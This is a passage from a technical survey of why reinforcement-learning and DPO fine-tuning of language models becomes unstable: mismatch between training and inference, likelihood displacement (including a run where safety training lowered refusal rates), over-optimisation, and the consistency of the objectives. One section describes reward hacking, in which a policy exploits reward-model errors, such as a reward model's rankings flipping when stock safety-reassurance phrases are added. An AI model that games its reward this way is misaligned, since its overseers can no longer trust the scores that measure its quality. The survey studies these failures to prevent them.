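Taking the probabilities from vLLM gives the ratio its correct denominator, but the gradient still improves the policy as the trainer computes it. In a check on the first 10 steps of training on grade-school maths, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the wrong direction for the reward, compared with none when using VeXact. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that an update can improve the trainer's version of the policy while worsening the version that people use. They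 check each update after loading it into the inference engine and undo those that fail. With 8-bit text generation, this gave the best average results among the methods they tried on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B.

### Why small errors grow

The VeXact experiments do not explain how such small errors become large enough to end a run. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to optimisation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 maths problems, with 16 responses per prompt, one step per batch and a learning rate (the size of each parameter update) of 10⁻⁶. Accuracy collapsed at around step 300, as the mismatch rose sharply. Reducing the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch.

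A rate that low from the start would waste the early, stable part of training, so they looked for an early warning of instability and found one in response length. Around step 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They prove that the bias from the mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the length, so this growth raises the upper bound on the bias by a factor of 9 to 16. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept the 4B model stable, while 250 only delayed the collapse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best interval was 160. Based on these two models, they suggest an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which the length jumps.

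Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is an optimisation problem rather than a matter of precision, partly because training also collapsed with FP16, a number format with finer resolution than the usual BF16. This is weak evidence against a numerical cause, since FP16 reduces the mismatch without removing it. The stronger version of their claim is also hard to reconcile with the VeXact runs, which stayed stable at the same learning rates as the failing vLLM runs. However, Zhang and colleagues do show that a run can stay stable despite the mismatch if its steps are small enough. Testing several learning rates with both exact and inexact inference engines would separate the effects of learning rate and mismatch more cleanly.

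Marek and Ryabinin offer a mechanism in which both matter. Let p be the trainer's distribution over the next token, q the inference engine's distribution, and s = ∇ log p. The expected update at any point in a response splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,\,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

When p and q are equal, the average of s is zero and the drift disappears. Otherwise, a positive average reward moves the trainer's probabilities towards the inference engine's, regardless of how individual tokens affect the reward.

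Suppose there are two possible tokens and every response earns a reward of 1, so neither token is better. The trainer gives the first token a probability of 0.50, but rounding errors in the inference engine raise the token's log-odds by 0.04, so the engine samples it with probability 0.51. The expected update then raises the trainer's probability. If the engine's weights stayed fixed, the increase would stop when the trainer reached 0.51. But developers copy the new weights into the engine, where the same error raises the probability above the trainer's again, and the increase continues. Given enough steps, the policy would choose the first token nearly every time, even though both tokens earn the same reward. A lower learning rate slows this loop, and using identical programs for the trainer and the engine prevents it.

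Their remedy, *score centering*, subtracts the average of s under q, which cancels the drift without importance weights. They tested it on competition maths with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base by lowering the inference engine's numerical precision. With 8-bit generation, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy. When they also stored the engine's record of earlier tokens in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52%. Marek and Ryabinin chose such severe mismatches so that failures would appear within a few hundred steps, assuming that milder ones do the same damage more slowly.

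Qi and colleagues attribute the instability to a few large updates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. They looked for the smallest change that would prevent one method from collapsing. They needed only to block updates that followed a below-average reward and had lowered the sampled token's probability by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of all updates. A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if it started at 0.5 or higher, so these were high-probability tokens, not the low-probability ones that Li and colleagues worry about.

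There is also some tension with the drift account. In a test by Marek and Ryabinin, training on fresh samples was least stable when rewards were 0 or 1 with nothing subtracted, so no response got a negative coefficient. Both findings could hold if drift gradually widens the mismatch and a few large negative updates then make the run collapse, but neither study tests that sequence.

The studies also disagree about truncated importance sampling, probably the most familiar correction:

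| Study | Model, all on maths | Result with truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Prevented collapse, while masking did not |
| *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* | Qwen3-1.7B | Closely tracked the VeXact run when combined with rejecting badly mismatched responses |
| Qi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Collapsed earlier than without truncation |
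| Marek and Ryabinin | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 51% accuracy against 52% for score centering at moderate mismatch, and 12% against 30% at severe mismatch |

DPPO has an equally mixed record. It was the most stable method in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, but when Marek and Ryabinin added three levels of noise to the inference engine's weights, DPPO collapsed at about steps 160, 80 and 20. They also found that PPO's clipping worked with stale samples but failed under numerical error. A correction that works in one system may therefore fail in another. Matching the two programs is the most dependable fix, but it slows text generation and takes a lot of engineering.

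### When the policy exploits the reward model

Training with a learned reward can also fail when the reward rises as intended. The reward model only estimates what people prefer, and the policy learns to produce whatever that model scores highly, including responses it overrates.

A single reward error can dominate the optimal policy. Suppose the three-response example from the derivation of DPO has a worthless fourth response, D, which the reference policy gives once in a thousand times, and the reward model mistakenly gives D a reward of 10. With β = 1, D's weight in the optimal policy is 0.001 × e^10 ≈ 22, while the other three responses together have a weight of 2.8, so the policy answers D 89% of the time. Raising β to 2 lowers this to 9%, but also makes the policy less sensitive to the real differences between A, B and C.

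A noisy gradient can hide this problem for a while. With groups of 64 responses, the reference policy would produce D in only about 6% of groups, and D can't be reinforced until it is sampled. Better optimisation exposes the error sooner. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that people's preference for the policy's summaries rose under light optimisation and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement.

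*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives examples of such errors. The researchers edited pairs of responses without changing their substance and looked for cases in which the reward model reversed its ranking. In one example, the reward model correctly preferred 2 August 1776 to 4 July as the date on which delegates signed the Declaration of Independence. The ranking flipped when the researchers added a warning that the August answer might be harmful or misleading and a note that the July answer was helpful and safe. They also reversed rankings by replacing words with synonyms, which they chose using the reward model's gradients. A policy in training receives only scores, so it is more likely to find a stock phrase of reassurance than one of those synonyms.

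The corrections for mismatch and variance do not help here. Developers can increase β, stop training early, or collect new preferences on the policy's current responses and refit the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* instead suppresses the internal features that its edits activate, without retraining the reward model, and reports far fewer reversed preferences on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy.

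### From checked answers to learned preferences

Almost all the collapse experiments reward a maths answer with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The mismatch carries over to preference training, because the two programs' outputs differ before the response is scored, and the formula for drift holds for any reward. However, the mismatch may end preference-training runs at a quite different rate. The main VeXact runs and those of Zhang and colleagues allowed responses of more than 8,000 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty. Their upper bound on the bias is 256 times lower for a 500-token answer than for an 8,000-token one, given the same error per token and range of rewards. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy should also restrain the drift, though these experiments did not test that.

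Qi and colleagues ran DPPO and GRPO on a learned preference reward. They trained Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on general assistant prompts and scored the responses with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. With both models, DPPO raised the reward faster and further than GRPO. The Qwen model also won about 80% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses, so the gain was not confined to the reward model's scores. These runs support the argument about clipping, but they provide little evidence of how common collapse is in preference training.

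Vanishing gradients also take a different form with a learned score. Exact ties within a group are rare, whereas they are common with 0-or-1 rewards, so the group nearly always yields some gradient. However, small differences in score may not reflect real differences in quality.

The scalar reward as such causes few of these faults. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, keep the scalar reward and drop the policy gradient. They start from the same formula for the optimal policy as DPO, with the inference engine's policy μ as the reference, and fit it by least squares:

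$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\mu(y_i|x)} - \big(r(x,y_i)-\hat V(x)\big)\right)^2, \qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

Here V̂ estimates β log Z(x) from a group of G responses, whereas DPO removes that term by comparing two responses. If the estimate is exact, the optimal policy minimises the loss even when the responses come from an old policy, so the method needs no importance weights. Ritter and colleagues report that it beat GRPO with importance sampling on three maths competitions. They also report that it matched DeepCoder, a coding model trained with a version of GRPO, using about a third as many generated responses, and that it still worked when the inference engine was 400 gradient steps behind the trainer.

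DPO on recorded pairs similarly avoids stale samples and mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer. Its loss takes the responses as given, whatever their source, and one program can compute all four log-probabilities, those of both responses under both the policy and the reference model. The deployed inference engine will still differ slightly from the trainer, but this doesn't affect training because the recorded pairs are the only samples used.

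## Where preference-likelihood training becomes unstable

The DPO loss often falls smoothly throughout training, but it measures only how well the policy fits the preference labels. It can keep falling while the responses the policy generates get worse.

### Labels that always agree

For one preference pair, let h be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The pair adds log(1 + e^(−h)) to the loss. This term is 0.693 at the start of training, when h = 0, and falls to 0.0067 at h = 5 and 0.000045 at h = 10. If the labels are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as h increases, so h can grow without limit as the rejected response's probability goes to zero.

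The gradient of the loss with respect to h has size 1/(1 + e^h), so if h moves in proportion to its gradient, it grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Each tenfold cut in the loss then takes about ten times as many steps, and a short run may end before the problem appears.

Many datasets record only one label per pair, which the loss treats as unanimous even if 40% of raters would have disagreed. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. They prove that the DPO loss approaches its lowest value only as the rejected responses' total probability goes to zero. The preferred responses need only keep some positive probability, however small. Changing β alters how fast training approaches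 this limit, but not the limit itself. Language models don't have a separate parameter for each response, but with billions of parameters and one label per pair, they may be flexible enough to behave similarly.

A reward model has the same problem in principle, because developers fit it with the same logistic loss. But they can stop or regularise that fit while the scores are still finite, so the KL penalty only has to counteract a finite reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes to Azar and colleagues the similar argument that removing the learned reward also removes an important source of regularisation.

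### A falling loss and a worse policy

This example uses the three responses from the derivation of DPO, with rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and β = 1. The data contain a single label, "C over B".

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.70 |
| Probability moves to A | 0.94995 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.10 |
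| A stays the same | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.0007 | 1.00 |

The second policy cuts the loss by 99.9%, because C is now 1,000 times as likely as B. Yet C has fallen to a quarter of its original probability, and nearly all the probability is now on A, the worst response. The KL-regularised objective, which DPO is supposed to maximise, falls from 0.7 to −0.44. The third policy is much better, even though its loss is practically the same.

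The policy that training reaches depends on how the network's parameters connect the responses. If each response had its own score, a gradient step would raise C's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave A's unchanged. By the time C was 1,000 times as likely as B, C would have a probability of 0.94 and A 0.06. The bad outcome therefore requires shared parameters, which every language model has.

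Fisch and colleagues use a bag-of-words model, which draws every word independently from one distribution, to show the effect of sharing. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "sat" and "ran", all equally likely at first, and "the cat sat" is labeled as preferred to "the cat ran". The first two words appear in both responses and cancel, so training only raises the score of "sat" and lowers that of "ran". The probability of the preferred sentence rises from 0.016 to 0.022, then falls. Once each score has moved by 3, that probability is 0.002, the probability of "sat sat sat" is 0.75, and the loss with β = 1 is 0.0025.

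A real language model takes word order into account and should fail less crudely, but *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang et al., 2025) reports the same rise and fall in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, trained with DPO. The preferred responses slowly gained probability and then lost it, while the rejected ones lost probability throughout.

### Why preferred responses lose probability

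*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even though the loss decreases. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

A formula from Jian and colleagues shows how displacement starts. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x), and η for the learning rate. One small step on a single pair changes the preferred response's log-probability by

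$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) \;\approx\; \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\Big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\Big)$$

The first term in the bracket comes from raising the probability of the preferred response. The second is a side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected response, which also lowers the probability of other responses that depend on the same parameters. If the second term is larger, the preferred response loses probability. This can happen only when g_l has a larger norm than g_w.

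The gap between the two log-probabilities still widens, by an amount proportional to ‖g_w − g_l‖², so the loss decreases either way. Jian and colleagues claim that the preferred response always does at least as well in absolute probability, but this does not follow. If the preferred response falls from 0.90 to 0.81 and the rejected one from 0.010 to 0.008, the ratio rises although the preferred response loses far more probability.

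Razin and colleagues found displacement in a very simple setting. Each prompt was a statement, and the model agreed or disagreed in one token. They fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
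|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |

The last row shows the largest fall in probability, but it is harmless because the model's output still expresses agreement. In the other rows, the preferred and rejected answers meant nearly the same thing, and some of the probability moved to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

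A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, and that token's vector. Suppose these vectors had only one dimension, the strength of denial, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector towards less denial. A move of one unit changes the scores by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", so "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and training also adjusts the token vectors, but the direction from "Never" to "No" can still point partly towards "Yes".

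For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden vectors over all the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the bracket in the formula from Jian and colleagues, with the sign reversed and hidden vectors in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

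*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and barely changed the probability of most others. Many preferred responses became less likely only when the step covered a whole dataset, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to responses with related meanings. These findings seem to contradict the one-token results, but a single step doesn't show what happens later in training. In the Qwen run, the bracketed term in the formula for the preferred response was positive at first and then turned negative.

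### Training a model to refuse

Displacement can do damage when a developer tries to make a fairly safe model safer. Razin and colleagues took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests that a model should refuse, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred one.

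The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, much as in the "No" and "Never" example. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result.

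When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs with two non-refusals, or only on pairs with two refusals, refusal rates fell about as much as they had on the full dataset.

### Unequal gradients on the two responses

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trace DPO's instability to an imbalance between the preferred and rejected responses. Differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities gives

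$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \pi(y_w|x)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-h)}{\pi(y_w|x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \pi(y_l|x)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-h)}{\pi(y_l|x)}$$

If the preferred response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.001, the DPO loss's derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability is 400 times the size of its derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability. For β below 1, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit as that response's probability approaches zero. "3D-Properties" is named after three consequences: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, degradation into merely suppressing them, and dispersion of probability to responses outside the data.

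In a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, Yan and colleagues found that the preferred responses gained probability early on and then lost it, while responses that never appeared in the data gained probability.

The derivatives exaggerate the imbalance, however, because they are taken with respect to the two probabilities, which training changes only through the network's parameters. A small change in the parameters alters π(y|x) by an amount proportional to π(y|x) itself. This cancels the division by π, so a huge derivative need not produce a huge update. The result is the DPO gradient derived earlier, which weights both responses equally.

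Some asymmetry remains. In a model with one score per response, less likely responses have larger log-probability gradients, so as the rejected response becomes less likely, its gradient g_l grows relative to the preferred response's gradient g_w. If the responses share parameters, this can lower the preferred response's probability.

Yan and colleagues also compared DPO with reward-model training on the same data, using the 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose steadily, while the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward fluctuated. They attribute the difference to the reward model's gradients on the two scores being equal and opposite, but this can't be the reason, because DPO's gradients on its two implicit rewards are too. A more likely reason is that a reward model can score each response freely, while DPO's scores must come from probabilities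 that sum to one.

In their maths experiments, which used GPT-4 to grade the answers, the results depended on where the response pairs came from. When the pairs were sampled from the policy itself, the likelihood of the rejected responses fell most slowly, and the 13-billion-parameter model's share of answers with full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1%. When both responses came from other sources, that share fell to 26.8%. The 33-billion-parameter model improved in both cases, from 44.5% to 47.5% with pairs from the policy and to 46.6% with pairs from other sources. Sampling from the policy does not always prevent displacement, though, since Razin and colleagues also sampled from the policy in their refusal experiment and still observed it.

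### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Policy-gradient training can over-optimise by exploiting errors in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and training a second reward model on its labels. DPO shows much the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

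In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops widening the gap once it is large enough, each with seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to estimate how often the models' summaries were better than the human-written ones in the dataset.

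As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates first rose and then fell. With small β, most runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B model deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9B model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. The same curve that describes over-optimisation against a reward model also fitted these runs:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

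Here R is the win rate, and a and b are fitted constants. A quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as d increases than that it follows this particular formula.

A developer could not have used the training statistics to find the best checkpoint. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy was closely related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and this relation disappeared within each model size.

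Some of the decline may come from simple features such as length. The smaller models' implicit rewards depended more on response length, but correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences other than the preferred and rejected ones.

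### When displacement is harmless

A fall in the probability of preferred responses is often harmless, because many responses can be equally good. If probability moves from one correct explanation to five paraphrases of it, the model's answers are just as useful.

Preferred responses can also be expected to lose some probability when developers have already fine-tuned the reference policy on them, because they then resemble samples from that policy. For samples from the reference policy, the average change in log-probability is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the policy has changed. In the summarisation runs, win rates at first improved as the preferred responses lost probability, and declined only after that probability had fallen further.

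Preferred responses can lose probability even at the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective, as response B did in the derivation of DPO. Suppose rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, raters compare pairs of its responses, and β = 0.1. The rewards are so close together that raters can barely distinguish them, so the preferred responses have an average reward of only 0.005. At the optimum, the log-probability of a response with reward r changes by r/β − 0.5, which averages −0.45 for the preferred responses. The typical preferred response loses about a third of its probability because the policy has moved towards the highest-reward responses, while preferred responses are on average only slightly better than the rest.

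The log-probability of preferred responses is therefore a poor indicator of harmful displacement on its own. To detect it, developers have to sample from the policy and check which responses have gained probability.

### Remedies

Each of the available fixes addresses only one of two faults. Some keep the gap between the preferred and rejected responses finite, while others support the preferred response so that the two responses don't both lose probability.

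| Remedy | Keeps the gap finite for one-sided labels | Counters displacement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Yes | No | Needs an estimate of how often raters disagree |
| IPO | Yes | No | Changes the meaning of the optimum |
| Likelihood term on preferred responses | No | Yes | Favours copying the recorded answers |
| Explicit KL penalty | Yes | Yes | Adds a second weight to tune |
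| Filtering similar pairs | No | Yes, in the refusal test | Throws away data |

*Soft labels* assign a preference a probability p instead of treating it as certain. The loss for a pair becomes −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h), which is lowest at h = log(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.9, the best value of the gap h is 2.2 rather than infinity. In the example with one label, the loss is then lowest when C is six times as likely as B. Soft labels don't prevent displacement, however, because a policy that gives A 0.93, B 0.01 and C 0.06 also has this ratio.

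Fisch and colleagues get finite targets from a reward model. They use a squared loss to train the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two responses matches the difference between the reward model's scores. Training remains supervised, but it again depends on a separate reward model and is exposed to that model's errors.

One experiment tested reward-model targets on summarisation data in which the share of pairs won by the longer summary was controlled. When the longer summary won at most half the time, contrary to the preferences of the reward model used for evaluation, all the methods with reward-model targets beat both DPO and IPO. On ordinary helpfulness data the gain was small. The best version, which used five reward models, beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

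IPO's finite target may explain its better results in the summarisation runs, but Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too. Fisch and colleagues also point out an odd result of IPO assigning the same target gap to every pair. If the labels rank B above A and C above B, IPO places C two target gaps above A. Adding the consistent label that C beats A reduces the distance to 1.33 target gaps.

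Developers can counter displacement directly by adding −λ log π(y_w|x) to the loss, as in supervised fine-tuning. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals. It does not prevent divergence. If the only label is "C over B", the combined loss is lowest when C has all the probability. Yan and colleagues instead reduce β for the rejected response only, which weakens the training pressure to lower that response's probability. On a poetry task with β = 0.1 for the preferred response, lowering the rejected response's β below about 0.08 did not consistently improve results.

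An explicit penalty can address both faults. Fisch and colleagues add γ KL(π_ref‖π) to the DPO loss. This KL divergence is the reverse of the one in the usual objective, and developers can estimate it from responses sampled once from the reference policy. It becomes infinite if the trained policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference policy can produce. With γ = 0.1 and the single label "C over B", the best policy gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.021 and C 0.479. A keeps its reference probability, and all the probability B loses goes to C.

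In the tests with a length bias, though, this penalty did not improve on reward-model targets. It also moves the optimum closer to the reference policy, even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data, so the proof that DPO and two-stage RLHF share an optimum no longer applies.

Filtering leaves the loss unchanged and removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose more than they did with the added likelihood term. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that refusal rates began to fall again. When categories are as clear as refusal and compliance, developers could drop pairs whose two responses fall in the same category, so the score is more useful when no such categories exist.

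CHES filtering can also bias the preference data. The score subtracts ‖H_w‖² for the preferred response only, so reversing a pair's label can change whether the filter keeps it. If raters disagree about a pair, the filter may keep the labels that favour one response and discard those that favour the other, so the remaining data no longer reflect how often people prefer each.

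## What each objective converges to with unlimited data

Some of DPO's faults come from having too few labels. With one label per pair the loss has no finite minimum, but it does have one when many raters judge each pair and sometimes disagree. An estimate is *consistent* if it converges to a stated target as the amount of data grows without limit. The word means little until someone names the target, and work on preference training uses at least three:

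- the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, or equivalently the probabilities with which raters prefer one response to another
- the KL-regularised optimum, which is the best policy for a given reward, reference policy and β
- an ideal distribution over responses, which a theorist assumes to exist and to shape the raters' choices

A method can be consistent for one of these targets and miss the others however much data it gets.

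### What the labels determine

Suppose raters prefer one response to another with probability p, and a model predicts q. Over unlimited labels, the average logistic loss for this pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)\;=\;H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

H(p) is the entropy of the label, which no model can reduce. The KL term measures how far the model's predicted probability q is from the true probability p, and it is zero only when q = p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts the true probability. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, 88% of raters prefer C to A. Predicting 88% gives a loss of 0.365, predicting 95% gives 0.402 and predicting 75% gives 0.419.

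If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one response is preferred to another equal the difference between their true rewards. So with unlimited data, a model that can represent the true rewards recovers the reward difference between any two responses linked directly or indirectly by comparisons. This applies to both a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward, because both use the same loss.

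*Beyond RLHF* bounds the error when data is limited. If the true preference probabilities come from one of a finite set of N candidate policies, the average squared error in the probabilities predicted from n preference pairs is at most 4 ln(N/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the root-mean-square error is at most about six percentage points.

A small error in a preference probability can produce a large error in the reward gap. Raising the probability from 50% to 51% increases the gap by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% increases it by 0.70. Reward gaps are therefore hardest to estimate when raters almost always prefer the same response.

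Even perfect knowledge of the reward differences does not determine a policy. DPO multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), whereas the reference-free loss with exponent γ makes each probability proportional to exp(r/γ):

| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| Reference-free, γ = 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
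| Reference-free, γ = 2 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 |

Each of these policies predicts the raters' preferences perfectly under its own formula, so we can't tell from any amount of preference data which one is right. The choice depends on an assumption about how a good policy relates to what raters prefer.

### An ideal distribution as the target

Most consistency results for RLHF show convergence to the optimum of the RLHF objective with the true reward. *Beyond RLHF* calls this a tautology because such results give no reason to want that optimum. The paper instead targets an ideal language model π*, and its preference model amounts to a Bradley–Terry model with reward γ log π*. The exponent γ controls how strongly raters' choices depend on differences in probability under π*. If π* makes one response ten times as likely as another, raters choose it 91% of the time when γ = 1 but only 56% of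 the time when γ = 0.1.

The main theorem concerns the policy π̂ that minimises the reference-free loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\big]\;\le\;K\cdot\frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

so the error falls in proportion to 1/n. The theorem needs all of the following:

- Raters follow the preference model above, with the same γ that the loss uses.
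- The pairs are independent, and both responses in a pair come from independent draws from one distribution μ.
- The set Π of candidate policies is finite and contains π*.
- Under every candidate policy, each response's log-probability lies within R of the average for responses drawn from μ.
- The coverage coefficient C is finite, which means roughly that the compared responses include those that π* would produce.
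- Training finds the candidate with the lowest loss, and the loss has no KL penalty.

The proof starts from the bound on preference probabilities. The limit R keeps those probabilities away from 0 and 1, so a small error in them implies a small error in the log-probability ratios. Coverage extends this result from the responses in the data to those π* would give. For small errors, the KL divergence is about half the mean squared error in the log-probabilities, so it also shrinks as 1/n. An earlier argument by other researchers used a looser inequality at this last step, which would give only 1/√n.

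The constant K grows roughly as e^(8R + 4γR). With R = 1 and γ = 0.5, the full factor in front of C ln(|Π|/δ)/n is about 160,000. R = 1 means every response has a probability within a factor of e of a typical one. Language models make gibberish less likely than sensible text by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so a realistic R would be in the hundreds. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges, but gives no useful estimate of how many comparisons a language model needs. The paper lists the exponential dependence on R as something to improve.

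Gibberish is also a problem for the preference model. Suppose raters choose a good answer over gibberish 99.9% of the time. With γ = 1, a good answer is then 999 times as likely under π* as any single gibberish string. But there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so π* would write gibberish almost every time. Avoiding this would take a γ below about 0.01. In practice, gibberish stays rare because training starts from a model that rarely writes it and uses a KL penalty. DPO's target itself keeps gibberish rare, because a response that is very unlikely under the reference policy stays very unlikely at the optimum unless its reward is enormous.

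### The entropy correction to RLHF

If this preference model is right, standard RLHF converges to the wrong policy. The reward is γ log π* plus a constant, so the KL-regularised optimum is

$$\pi_\beta(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\pi^*(y|x)^{\gamma/\beta}$$

With a fixed β, the reference policy still influences the result after unlimited data. If developers lower β towards zero as the data grow, the policy eventually gives only the most likely response. *Beyond RLHF* calls this the dilemma of RLHF. Some settings avoid it, such as a uniform reference policy with β = γ, but the usual method does not ensure them.

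How much this matters depends on the reference policy. Suppose the ideal distribution is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) and γ = 1. If the reference policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the best β is 0.69, which leaves a KL divergence of only 0.0001 from the ideal. If the reference policy is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), even the best β leaves a divergence of 0.077, because no β can correct the reference policy's excess probability on B.

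The paper also includes a small simulation with 10 prompts and 10 possible responses. Even with the best β for each of several sample sizes up to 65,536 comparisons, RLHF's error levels off above zero. The simulated reference policy is only about 0.01 from the ideal in KL divergence, so the simulation shows that RLHF is inconsistent for π* but not that the error is large.

The proposed correction adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability:

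$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\gamma H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

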